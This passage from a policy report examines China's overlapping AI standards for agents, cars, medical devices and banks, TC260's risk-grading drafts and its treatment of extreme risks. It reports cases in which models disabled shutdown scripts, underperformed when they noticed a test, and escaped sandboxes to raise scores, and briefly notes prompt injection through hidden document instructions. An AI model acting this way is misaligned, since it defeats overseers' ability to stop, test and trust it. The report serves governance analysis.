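Buyers could also easily confuse two grading scales. The guide from Xinhuanet, the state news agency's website, and CAICT ranks assistants from L1, with basic protection, to L5, which should withstand advanced and persistent attacks. TC260 is planning its own classification of AI applications by security needs. Without a single body in charge, organisations with a commercial interest can also write the guidance. The Xinhuanet and CAICT guide recommends connecting assistants to authoritative sources of knowledge, and Xinhuanet's own report, *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026), promotes the agency's news archive as one.

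Overlap seems worse for agents than for companions, as the argument about divided authority implies. So far, most of it is between voluntary texts, which takes up developers' time but does not lower the safety requirements anyone must meet. Once the mandatory standard exists, the Standardization Law will forbid recommended and sector standards from setting lower requirements, but it will not make incompatible technical designs compatible.

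A few institutes are also involved in several of these efforts, which should reduce outright contradictions. CNCERT warned about OpenClaw and is now drafting the mandatory standard. CAICT wrote the grading guide with Xinhuanet and has a vice-chair in WG9. In November it led a voluntary pact on agents with companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact to Govern* (2026) lists the pact's eight commitments, which include stronger security and user protection but also faster use of agents in industry.

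The larger problem arises before any agent-specific requirement becomes binding. Zhao discusses a new national plan from the Party's cyberspace commission that calls for better assessment and filing of agents, companions and models that run on devices. Filing gave the recommended standard on generative AI most of its force, and it could do the same for the voluntary texts on agents. If officials begin to assess agents before the mandatory standard is ready, they will have to choose among those texts, and provincial offices may not all choose the same ones.

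## Sector standards for cars, medicine and finance

AI agents were a new product with no established regulator, so several bodies could write about them at once. Long before large models, cars, medical devices and banks had regulators that could keep a product off the market or penalise a firm. Those regulators have mostly added AI to their existing rules, so what a developer must prove depends heavily on the industry.

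### What the driving standard requires

China's first mandatory standard on automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. SAMR and the SAC approved it on 30 July 2026, and MIIT, which organised the drafting, released it in early August. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where the system drives but a person must take over when asked, and at Level 4, where the system drives under defined conditions without needing a person to take over. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) notes that the standard excludes automated parking. A separate mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

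According to MIIT's announcement, the national automotive standards committee began work in 2025, so the text took at most 19 months from first draft to approval. The drafters could build on a recommended standard from 2024, which the new one replaces.

A carmaker must first show that its organisation can manage safety from design through to after sale. It must also compile a safety file on each system. According to Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, the file covers the system's functions and architecture, the risks the carmaker has identified, and what it has done about them. A 17-page appendix explains how to compile the file.

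The central requirement is that the system drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive human. Several narrower requirements are easier to check. Sun Hang, one of the drafters, explained some of them in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026):

- A Level 3 system must check that the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt.
- It must also judge whether the driver is fit to take over, using at least two signs such as closed eyes or a lowered head, in cycles of no more than 30 seconds.
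- If a Level 3 system cannot continue safely, it should bring the vehicle to rest at the roadside, out of the way of traffic.
- A Level 4 system should reach a safe area that does not obstruct traffic, which Sun describes as a stricter requirement.

Inspectors review the company's safety management and the file, and then a third-party laboratory runs confirmation tests. Beijing Youth Daily's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026) names the three standards for these tests: GB/T 41798 for the test track, GB/T 44719 for public roads and GB/T 47025 for simulation. All three are recommended standards, so the test methods are easier to revise than the duty. This arrangement would also suit the agent standard.

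Confirmation tests alone cannot establish that a system is as safe as an attentive driver. Suppose such drivers have a serious crash once every 10 million kilometres. A system exactly as safe would have about a 5% chance of covering 30 million kilometres without one, so a maker would need at least that much crash-free driving to be reasonably confident that its system was no worse. No laboratory will drive that far for each model, and a large software update would arguably restart the count. The inspection therefore depends a good deal on the safety file and on whether inspectors are willing to challenge it.

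The driving standard gives little sign that MIIT is going easy on an industry it promotes. It turned a voluntary text into a condition of sale, and according to Sun it is more detailed than the United Nations regulation on automated driving that was finished in June 2026. Chinese testers also have to include electric bicycles, which are common on Chinese roads. MIIT may have reason to be strict, since a few bad crashes could set the industry back by years.

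### Dividing up the car

MIIT approves vehicle models for production, but other ministries regulate what the vehicles do on the road and what data they collect. The table relies mainly on *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that its compiler produced with the help of language models and checked with experts in China.

| Subject | Lead body | Text | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
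| Safety of Level 3 and 4 systems | MIIT | GB 44721-2026 | July 2027 |
| Cybersecurity and software updates | MIIT | GB 44495 and GB 44496 | January 2026; new model applications from July 2026 |
| Recording of driving data | MIIT | GB 44497 | January 2026 |
| Vehicle data in general | MIIT | Draft mandatory standard | July 2028 (proposed) |
| General roadworthiness | Ministry of Public Security | GB 7258-2026 | July 2027 |
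| Obedience to traffic rules | Ministry of Public Security, under a draft law | Draft mandatory standard on testing | 12 months after publication (proposed) |
| Location and mapping data | Ministry of Natural Resources | GB 48319 and GB 48320 | October 2027 |

The Ministry of Natural Resources is involved because a car's cameras and other sensors can survey the land it drives through, and China restricts mapping on national security grounds. MIIT's draft on vehicle data also covers information about location and surroundings, so the two ministries' rules could easily contradict each other. Carmakers have until 19 December 2026 to point out any conflicts in the MIIT draft.

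A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading in August 2026, would settle more of the division. Article 96 of the draft would require a vehicle to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules when its maker applies for production approval. This test partly overlaps with MIIT's, since a car that runs red lights should fail both. But driving lawfully and driving safely are different enough to justify testing both, because a car can obey every rule and still brake so abruptly that the vehicle behind hits it.

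Article 97 would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the system is driving, unless it can prove the system did not cause them. Article 101 would have the Ministry of Public Security organise risk assessments with other departments, after which the authorities could suspend a system that MIIT had approved. Two ministries would thus have a chance to catch a dangerous system, MIIT before sale and the Ministry of Public Security afterwards.

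Cities divide responsibility among agencies in the same way. In Xiamen's draft road-testing rules, the industry bureau coordinates and checks vehicle approvals, the transport bureau supervises commercial operation, and the traffic police issue temporary plates and deal with crashes. Requirements also differ between cities. Shanghai normally requires one remote safety officer for each driverless test vehicle but can approve one for every three, while Jiangmen, in Guangdong, requires at least one for every three. This looks more like a difference in caution than in local conditions. Chongqing's legislation covers driving on mountain roads, which is a better reason for a local rule.

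### Medical devices

The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) regulates drugs and medical devices. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers only have to file Class I devices, but they must register Class II devices with a provincial authority and Class III devices with the NMPA.

The NMPA's 2021 guidance classifies AI software by the data it processes and how doctors use the result. Software that analyses data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose is itself a medical device. It falls into Class III if its algorithm is not yet well proven in medicine and it supports clinical decisions, for example by identifying a lesion or planning treatment. Software that only measures or processes data for a doctor's reference falls into Class II.

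Under the same guidance, software that uses other information, such as a patient's description of symptoms or the conclusions of a written report, is not a medical device. This distinction made sense for image analysis but seems odd for large language models. A model that suggests cancer from a chest scan would need Class III registration, while one that does so from the radiologist's typed report might need none. Economic Information Daily's *多款产品获市场准入* (2026) mentions newer NMPA rules on medical large models, which may have narrowed this gap.

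The NMPA thoroughly reviews products that do count as devices. In its 2022 guidelines, it asks makers to document where their data came from, how they designed and tested the algorithm, and how it performs clinically. Major updates need new approval. A change to the algorithm normally counts as a major update, but retraining on additional data does so only if performance changes significantly. By October 2025 the NMPA had approved more than 110 Class III standalone software products based on deep learning, according to Economic Information Daily. A chest-scan product from United Imaging Intelligence has since become the first device built on a medical large model to enter the special review channel for innovative devices.

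The sector standards for medical devices carry the code YY/T. The main AI series, YY/T 1833, covers terminology, dataset quality and dataset annotation. Other standards are very specific. In September 2026, the NMPA approved one that sets quality requirements for the brainwave recordings that developers use with AI algorithms in brain-computer interfaces, and it takes effect a year later (Xinhua, *首个人工智能+脑机接口医疗器械标准发布*, 2026). A cybersecurity committee would probably struggle to write that standard well.

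The NMPA's inspection centre added a guide for inspectors in November 2026. *《人工智能医疗器械检查要点》发布* (2026), a trade report, says the guide applies to standalone AI software and to AI components inside other devices. The centre had published the draft only a month before.

For diagnostic tools, these requirements are more demanding than GB/T 45654, the recommended safety standard for public generative AI services. A model could answer 95% of that standard's questions acceptably and still miss half the tumours in a set of scans.

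TC260 has also started to address hospitals, but its guidance covers how staff use AI rather than the product itself. Its June 2026 draft guide would keep doctors as the decision-makers, require them to review AI suggestions, and let patients refuse AI-assisted care, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). This complements device registration fairly well, because the NMPA's approval of an accurate product does not stop a tired doctor from accepting every suggestion.

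### Banks and insurers

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, issues the JR/T standards for finance. Its main AI standard, JR/T 0221-2021, explains how to evaluate an algorithm for security, explainability, accuracy and performance. A 2023 standard, JR/T 0287, gives guidance on what institutions should disclose about their algorithms. The 2021 standard came out more than a year and a half before ChatGPT, when banks mostly used AI to score loans or flag fraud.

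A different body, the National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), supervises banks and insurers day to day. In June 2026 it issued guidance on the safe development and use of AI, which Beijing Business Today called the first of its kind for the industry. People's Daily Online's *金融监管总局出台新规* (2026) reports that the guidance calls for managing AI throughout its life cycle, controlling the introduction of high-risk uses more strictly, and protecting data and personal information. The guidance is not a technical standard, but banks have good reason to follow it because the NFRA inspects them.

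Responsibility is more divided in banking than in cars or medical devices, because the body that writes the banking AI standards is not the main supervisor of the firms that use them. MIIT organises the driving standard and also approves the vehicles, and the NMPA issues medical device standards and also approves the devices.

The rules also appear less complete. In *全球金融大模型应用、存在问题及对中国的借鉴*, Chen Guowang (2026) describes a chatbot that wrongly promised a financial institution's customers a guaranteed return on deposits. The regulator summoned the institution, which had to compensate the customers. Chen, who heads a banking research institute, wants a common standard for testing financial large models and independent bodies to apply it, which implies that the existing JR/T standards are inadequate. He also proposes classifying lending, trading, insurance underwriting and claims as high-risk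 uses that require approval by the firm's risk committee, a report to the regulator and human intervention.

China's leaders have not signalled a rush to regulate. In October 2026 the central bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, promised to advance AI in finance steadily, National Business Daily reported. In its November report on financial work, the State Council spoke of exploring AI's uses while guarding against risks from models.

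### One model in three places

Suppose a company has filed a general-purpose language model with the CAC and now licenses it to a carmaker, a hospital and a bank. What the model has to satisfy depends on the job each customer gives it:

| Use | Sector requirements | Force | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: answers questions and sets the navigation | GB 44495 on cybersecurity; GB 44496 on updates | Mandatory | MIIT |
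| Car: forms part of a Level 3 or 4 driving system | The same, plus GB 44721 and, for mapping data, GB 48319 and GB 48320 | Mandatory, the last three from 2027 | MIIT; Ministry of Natural Resources |
| Hospital: summarises notes for doctors | TC260's healthcare guide | Draft guidance | Health authorities |
| Hospital: suggests a diagnosis from scans | Class III registration; YY/T 1833 | Registration compulsory; standards recommended | NMPA |
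| Bank: answers customers' questions | JR/T 0221 and JR/T 0287; NFRA guidance | Recommended; supervisory guidance | Central bank; NFRA |
| Bank: advises staff on loan applications | The same, probably with the controls on high-risk uses | Recommended; supervisory guidance | Central bank; NFRA |

The CAC's general rules also apply, but unevenly. The car assistant and the bank's chatbot serve the public, so GB/T 45654 applies through the filing system and the labelling rules cover what they generate. The loan adviser and the hospital tools serve only staff, which probably puts them outside both. The general rules therefore tend not to cover some of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, leaving protection to the sector regulator. For the scan reader, the NMPA's review more than makes up for this. For loans, a customer's protection depends on how seriously the bank takes the NFRA's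 guidance. The note summariser has the weakest protection, although a summary that leaves out an allergy could kill a patient.

The sectors also handle model updates differently. If the developer fixes a fault in the model, the carmaker can send out the new version under the standard on software updates, and the bank can install it after its own checks. The hospital may have to keep using the faulty scan reader until the NMPA has approved the change. This protects patients from careless updates but also delays good ones. Neither approach is obviously wrong, because a new release of a general-purpose model can be better at most tasks but worse at reading scans.

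Each sector regulator also sees only its own part of the problem. If hidden instructions in a document could take over the model, all three customers would be exposed, and the bank might find out first. None of the sector rules described here clearly requires the bank to warn the other two. MIIT could warn them through its vulnerability database, as it did with OpenClaw, if someone reports the flaw.

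Dividing the work by industry seems mostly sensible, because the tests for driving and diagnosis are stricter and more relevant than anything a general AI standard is likely to contain. It works less well for software that falls just outside the definition of a medical device, and for faults in a model that is used in more than one industry.

### TC260's draft on grading AI applications

TC260's draft standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications tries to give all industries a common way to sort them by risk. China Briefing (2026) explains the method. A developer or operator first classifies an application in three dimensions:

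- the setting, such as finance, healthcare or education
- the task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously
- how capable and autonomous the system is

It then estimates how likely each risk is and how bad the result would be, and assigns one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The overall grade is the highest level that applies, so an application with one major risk is graded major even if its other risks are low. This avoids a weakness of the 90% rule in GB/T 45654, which lets good answers on one subject make up for bad ones on another.

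The six uses in the example fit the scheme easily. The driving system counts as autonomous control and carries serious physical risks, while the scan reader and loan adviser count as decision support. The car assistant mainly generates content, so it would presumably get a low grade unless it could also control the vehicle.

Comments on the draft were almost certainly due on 13 September 2026, but China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert both give the year as 2027. China Briefing takes the resulting 14-month window as a sign that the committee expects a lot of input. TC260 issued the draft on 15 July 2026, exactly 60 days before 13 September 2026, and *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) gives the same date of issue. Sixty days is the normal minimum comment period for a national standard, and Geopolitechs reports a window of about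 that length for TC260's 2024 draft on generative AI.

The draft is part of a larger set. TC260 published a draft of its general guide, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), in January. The guide says that general documents apply in every industry and that sector documents add to them. A companion draft on ethics followed in April, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). China Briefing reports that in July TC260 called for participants to help draft documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. A post on the news site Sina says that WG9 members voted the same month on whether to seek public comment on six sector documents, which cover those three industries plus education, emergency management and government. The six would be national guidance documents (GB/Z), which have less force than even a recommended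 standard.

### Could the grades join the sector rules together?

The general guide already gives the five levels a practical use. It says every organisation that builds or runs an application should have an AI security maturity rating at least as high as the application's grade. Those that fall short should improve or hand the work to someone else. A small clinic could therefore be rated too low to run a high-grade diagnostic tool, even one the NMPA had approved. That might be good for patients, or it might deny the tool to places with few specialists.

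The guide also shows the limits of general requirements. For AI that controls physical equipment, it calls for tests of whether the system avoids unplanned collisions, violent shaking and repeated stalling. These tests are a reasonable starting point for a warehouse robot, but they add nothing to the driving standard. Most safety requirements would still have to come from sector rules, whatever grade an application received.

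The existing scales are also hard to convert into the new one:

| Scheme | Levels | What a higher level means |
|---|---|---|
| Driving automation | 0 to 5 | The system does more of the driving |
| Medical devices | I to III | More risk to patients, and stricter review |
| TC260's draft | Five | More likely or more severe harm |

A Level 4 car may be safer than a Level 3 car because it does not rely on a distracted person to take over in time. A recommended standard cannot change the legal consequences of a medical device's class, so if TC260's method graded a Class II device as major, the maker would still need only provincial registration.

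The general guide's list of drafters is another reason for doubt. The named drafters include the health commission's statistics centre and two large state banks, but not the NMPA, which approves medical devices, or the central bank and the NFRA, which supervise banks. These regulators may have commented later, but they have less reason to adopt a scheme that they apparently did not help to design.

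Cars are even further behind, since road vehicles are not among the six sectors in WG9's vote. The automotive committee is preparing six guidance documents of its own on AI in vehicles, including one on risk assessment and governance, and is taking comments until 10 December 2026. TC260's own *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) could also complicate matters, because it has a separate appendix on grading AI risks that the final standard will need to match.

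SAMR's restrictions on sector standards should help somewhat by discouraging ministries from issuing rival grading standards, though ministries can still put their own categories in regulations and supervisory guidance. Finance looks like the sector that could most easily adopt the TC260 scheme. The NFRA wants tighter control over high-risk uses and could define them as applications graded major or above. Banks would then have to apply the TC260 method, so the NFRA would not need to devise its own.

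## Extreme risks: from safety framework to testable standard

Grading helps only with risks that somebody assesses. Sector regulators assess crashes, wrong diagnoses and bad loans, but none is clearly responsible for extreme risks, such as an AI system that its operators can no longer stop or one that helps someone make a biological weapon. These harms could begin in any industry, or inside an AI company before it has released anything. The CAC comes closest to having this responsibility because it guides TC260, which has described extreme risks every year since 2024 in its AI Safety Governance Framework.

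### The framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 has published a new version of its safety framework each September. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which carries the committee's own English text, dates the first to 9 September 2024. AI Safety in China judged that this version gave substantial attention to frontier risks, those of the most advanced models. But the framework still presented loss of control as a distant possibility. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control.

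Version 2.0 added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes two of Version 2.0's countermeasures for extreme risks. Developers should keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data and build in "circuit breakers" or a one-click control for emergencies. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (SESEC, 2025) lists the new principles for grading risks among the main changes.

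By version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 could cite reports about existing models. TC260 describes three kinds of behaviour:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script.
- Others noticed that they were in a test, then underperformed or hid what they had done to get a better result.
- Others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

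The last of these resembles a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, which The Straits Times also mentions. The newspaper adds that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around a British government test environment in August. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable.

The preface to version 3.0 also covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves in repeated rounds, each faster than the last. TC260 sees signs that this has begun and calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of development escape human control. It also proposes work on agreed norms for catastrophic AI risks.

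The framework covers loss of control in several parts. It classifies deceiving testers as a flaw in the model, an agent exceeding its permissions as a risk of use, and escape from human control as a secondary risk, alongside social, environmental and ethical effects. A standards committee could therefore work on agents and leave the rest for later, which is roughly what has happened.

The framework has a three-page annex on grading risks and a longer one on managing the risks of agents. Version 3.0 grades risks by the same three factors as version 2.0: where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The last factor suits ordinary harms, which grow with the number of users, but it is a poor guide to extreme ones because the most capable model in the country might have only a few dozen users, all of them at the company that built it. TC260's separate draft standard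 on grading applications considers the system's task instead of its scale, so the two schemes differ slightly. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing schemes for grading the risks of language models are fragmented, and proposes a new one with three levels.

All three versions are guidance. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when overseeing AI products.

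TC260 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. It wants developers, service providers and users to have distinct responsibilities. The division of work within the government is vaguer. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) summarises the role of government departments as improving rules, standards and monitoring, without making any one of them responsible for loss of control.

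### Loss of control, from framework to test

In January 2025, TC260 published a draft blueprint of the standards it would need to carry out version 1.0 of the safety framework. SESEC (2025) reports that the committee had published 12 recommended national standards, one technical document and three practice guides on AI security, and was working on eight more texts, one of them mandatory. The blueprint linked standards to three kinds of risk within AI systems (models and algorithms, data, and systems) and four kinds in their use (network, physical, cognitive and ethical). Loss of control is not one of the seven, though it could fit under models or ethics. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that technical standards plans from early 2025 covered frontier risks, at least in general terms.

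TC260 had not updated the blueprint for version 2.0 when it published its 2026 priorities for AI safety on 4 April. AI Safety in China lists six, which its working group on AI safety, WG9, will mostly have to carry out:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of organisations' AI security
- human-like companions
- agents
- guardrails, the controls that block dangerous inputs and outputs
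- data security and personal information

None of the April priorities is specifically about loss of control, although WG9's chair had called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting four days earlier. In May, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended WG9's next meeting and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). One of the 16 may deal with loss of control, but nothing in the April priorities indicates this.

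The nearest thing to a draft standard is the mandatory standard on agents, which should include human intervention in high-risk operations and an emergency shutdown. An inspector could check a shutdown requirement fairly easily by giving an agent a long task, ordering it to stop halfway, and seeing whether it stopped even though this meant failing the task. This test would cover the first of the behaviours in version 3.0, but it would not show whether the agent had already copied itself to another computer.

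The agent standard is also unlikely to apply before 2028, and it focuses on products for the public. Recursive self-improvement would probably start inside a company using one model to help build the next, with no public product for an inspector to test. MIIT's ethics review measures can cover such research, but they rely on committees' judgement rather than a set test.

The tests in GB/T 45654, the recommended standard on generative AI services, do not measure whether a model resists shutdown or deceives its testers. For general-purpose models, then, the safety framework had not led to tests for WG9's priorities, at least as those priorities stood in April 2026. Work on agents is one step further along, with a standard being drafted.

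Planning for incidents has a similar gap. In September 2025, TC260 released a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies. According to AI Safety in China, the guide sets out how to classify, grade and handle security incidents but does not explicitly address frontier risks. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thinks neither the Chinese nor the American government looks ready for a real loss of control, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on interviews by The Guardian.

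### Biological misuse

The record on biological weapons is similar. TC260 mentioned them in its February 2024 technical document on generative AI, in the passage on long-term risks that it then dropped from the national standard. That September, it warned in version 1.0 of the framework that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design, make and use such weapons. In version 2.0, it warned that extremists could use AI to retrieve the relevant knowledge. Sheehan and Singer consider the 2.0 text perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model involves dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

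TC260 could fairly easily turn the advice to keep such knowledge out of training data into a requirement. Developers already have to sample their data for illegal content, and TC260 could add a list of hazardous biological topics to check for. GB/T 45654 contains no such list, and biological weapons are not among its 31 listed risks, although a careful company might include some questions about them under terrorism or violence.

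| Stage | Loss of control | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | In all three versions, with reported cases in 3.0 | Warnings in 1.0 and 2.0, with a countermeasure |
| Standards plans, early 2025 | Frontier risks in general | Frontier risks in general |
| TC260's priorities, April 2026 | Not named; partly covered by agents and guardrails | Not named; partly covered by guardrails |
| Draft standard | Shutdown and human intervention planned for agents | None among the April priorities |
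| Test in GB/T 45654 | None | None specific to it |

Other parts of the government have paid uneven attention to the subject. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that the official white paper on arms control discussed the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals, but not AI's other uses in weapons of mass destruction or its use in cyberattacks. In September 2026, the same publication reported that the CAC had flagged risks from AI in biology alongside loss of control.

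Divided authority is a greater concern for biological misuse than for loss of control. Testing models can reduce the danger, but so can checks on laboratories and on companies that sell genetic material, and a cybersecurity committee has no control over those checks. A good policy would need several ministries to agree on which knowledge is dangerous and who should have access to it.

### What MIIT's institutes have tested

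Two institutes under MIIT run or plan their own safety benchmarks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has had one since 2024. On 10 February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added a frontier category that includes deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. As described, this is the closest any Chinese government institute has come to a test of the extreme risks in TC260's framework.

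| Part of CAICT's benchmark | Announced | Results published by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content, adversarial and application safety | 2024 | In 2025, only hallucinations and the security of coding models |
| Frontier safety | February 2026 | No systematic results |
| Safety in energy, finance, transport and other settings | February 2026 | No systematic results |
| Agents and agent platforms | February 2026 | Agents that run on users' devices |

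The table is based on AI Safety in China, which also notes that CAICT's test plans for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. The published results had become narrower in 2025, while officials were discussing a growing number of risks. Regulators cannot identify dangerous models using a benchmark that exists mostly as a list of categories.

The coding tests are a partial exception, because they bear on AI-assisted cyberattacks. AI Safety in China reports that in late 2025 a state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against such misuse. CAICT can therefore test for an extreme risk and publish an unflattering result, though it has done so for the risk closest to ordinary computer security, where MIIT's institutes have the most experience.

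MIIT's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began work on a separate benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre argued existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs, and was recruiting companies and experts to help. The benchmark will combine automated stress tests with human checks across content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

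The plan also covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as GB/T 45654, so the centre has very probably adopted TC260's list. This would spare companies from having to satisfy two unrelated lists, and it is some evidence that the ministries can work from a common text. But the plan would also carry over the list's omissions. MIIT would then have one institute with frontier categories and few results, and another building a large test platform around a list that leaves out loss of control.

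Concordia AI, a non-government body that runs its own platform for monitoring frontier risks, has published more. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold. Its tests have no role in the CAC's filing process.

### Why the tests are missing

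Divided authority explains less of the gap than one might expect. The framework, the blueprint, the 2026 priorities and GB/T 45654 all come from one committee, TC260, under one regulator. TC260 did not need MIIT's approval for its list of priorities, and it has turned other parts of the framework into standards quickly. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft the standard on grading, and it published a draft within ten months. The gap between CAICT's announcements and its results is also within a single institute.

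Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre that helped to write version 3.0, told state television that regular professional testing was incomplete and that governance across different fields needed strengthening. The fields Wang mentioned were data security and personal information, where the CAC already has a leading role, so the remarks are better evidence that testing is incomplete than that ministries are blocking each other.

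The division between CAICT and TC260 could matter more at the next stage. CAICT has the frontier categories, while TC260 writes the standard that officials use in filing. If CAICT developed a good test for deception, someone would have to bring it into TC260's work before developers had to pass it. CAICT could do this through its vice-chair in WG9, but neither body appears to have a duty to use that route.

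Priorities explain more of the lack of tests for extreme risks, especially biological misuse. GB/T 45654's reference method calls for at least 850 test questions on core socialist values and discrimination, but none on biological weapons. Adding 50 questions on dangerous biology to its refusal test would require no new science. Experts would need to write the questions and keep them somewhat secret, which is inconvenient but manageable.

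Growth competes with safety even within the framework. In version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes the spread of AI a main development strategy, as The News International notes. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that after issuing binding rules on generative AI, the CAC had become reluctant to issue more and instead kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The CAC has since issued binding rules on AI companions and proposed the mandatory standard on agents, so it was not reluctant in every area, but it may still be reluctant to regulate risks that have not yet harmed many Chinese users.

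The think tank that tested coding models openly took this view. It accepted that advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near future. If the think tank was CAICT, it added loss of control to its benchmark only a few months later. That could mean it had changed its mind, or that adding a category takes little effort.

The leadership's priorities are hard to read. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's *Forum* calls the speech his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it, meaning whether a model's goals match its developers' intentions. Officials might instead think of control first as a question of who operates AI. A speaker in ChinaTalk's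 *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says the government has moved AI safety much higher on its agenda without deciding what it thinks about it. If so, we would expect the framework to cover many extreme risks and the standards almost none, as they do.

Immature measurement better explains the lack of a mandatory standard for loss of control than for biological misuse. Dangerous behaviour may be rare enough for tests to miss. If a model tries to evade its controls in one of every 1,000 tasks on average, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 37% chance of missing it. Larger samples solve that problem only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, and version 3.0 describes models that do not. Nobody yet has a reliable way to verify that a model is not hiding something, so a mandatory standard could not properly require such verification.

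CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) acknowledges that AI safety testing is becoming harder and that traditional management methods fit AI poorly. Sheehan and Singer say that measurement is difficult in every country, though they judged in 2025 that China's testing of frontier risks lagged behind America's. This difficulty is a good reason not to set a pass mark for loss of control, but a weaker reason to have no test at all, since Chinese regulators set a pass mark for content before they could measure it precisely. A standard could require developers to run shutdown and deception tests and report the results, without setting a pass mark.

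Delay may explain part of the gap. WG9 is less than a year old, and the national standard on generative AI took about 22 months from the start of drafting to approval. If WG9 had begun a standard on loss of control the day version 3.0 came out, the same pace would bring approval in about July 2028. Delay explains the gap better for the reported cases in version 3.0 than for the basic scenario, which TC260 described two years earlier.

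### What parallel bodies contribute

Having several bodies work on extreme risks has also brought attention and skills that the CAC, with its background in online content, might not have supplied alone. CAICT included loss of control and dangerous misuse in a benchmark before TC260 included them in any standard with a test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director chairs WG9, knows how developers build advanced models. If China had given the whole subject to the CAC in 2023, the CAC's tests might have stayed focused on political content for longer.

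When several bodies work in parallel, a risk that one neglects also has a chance of being taken up by another. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence pivotal for the governance of frontier AI in China but note that it faces substantial challenges at home. Two groups of legal scholars who draft model AI laws highlighted extreme risks in early 2026, and one of them, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require developers to monitor and assess catastrophic risks. Scholars at Tongji University want a permanent centre to assess open models, which anyone can download and change.

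Open models are a good subject for such a centre, because tests before release are less informative for them. As TC260 notes in version 3.0, other people can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. A bank of biological questions would therefore work much better for a chatbot on a company's own servers than for a model that many outsiders have modified. Someone has to estimate what an open model could do without its safeguards, and institutes that study capabilities are better placed to do so than officials who review answers.

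Some developers have taken precautions without a standard requiring them. Concordia AI has reported on a staged release of GLM-5.3 and efforts to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks. Experts at several institutes can encourage such precautions by publishing methods that companies can copy. But their test results have little effect on developers. CAICT publishes its results without naming the models, and a developer whose model did badly on deception or loss of control could still meet every threshold in GB/T 45654.

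## How the requirements are enforced

Developers have most reason to care about a test when a bad result can delay a product. For public chatbots in China, this happens during filing, which the CAC controls and which takes place before launch. After launch, the CAC shares enforcement with MIIT, the police, market regulators and industry-specific regulators, each acting under its own laws.

### Filing a chatbot

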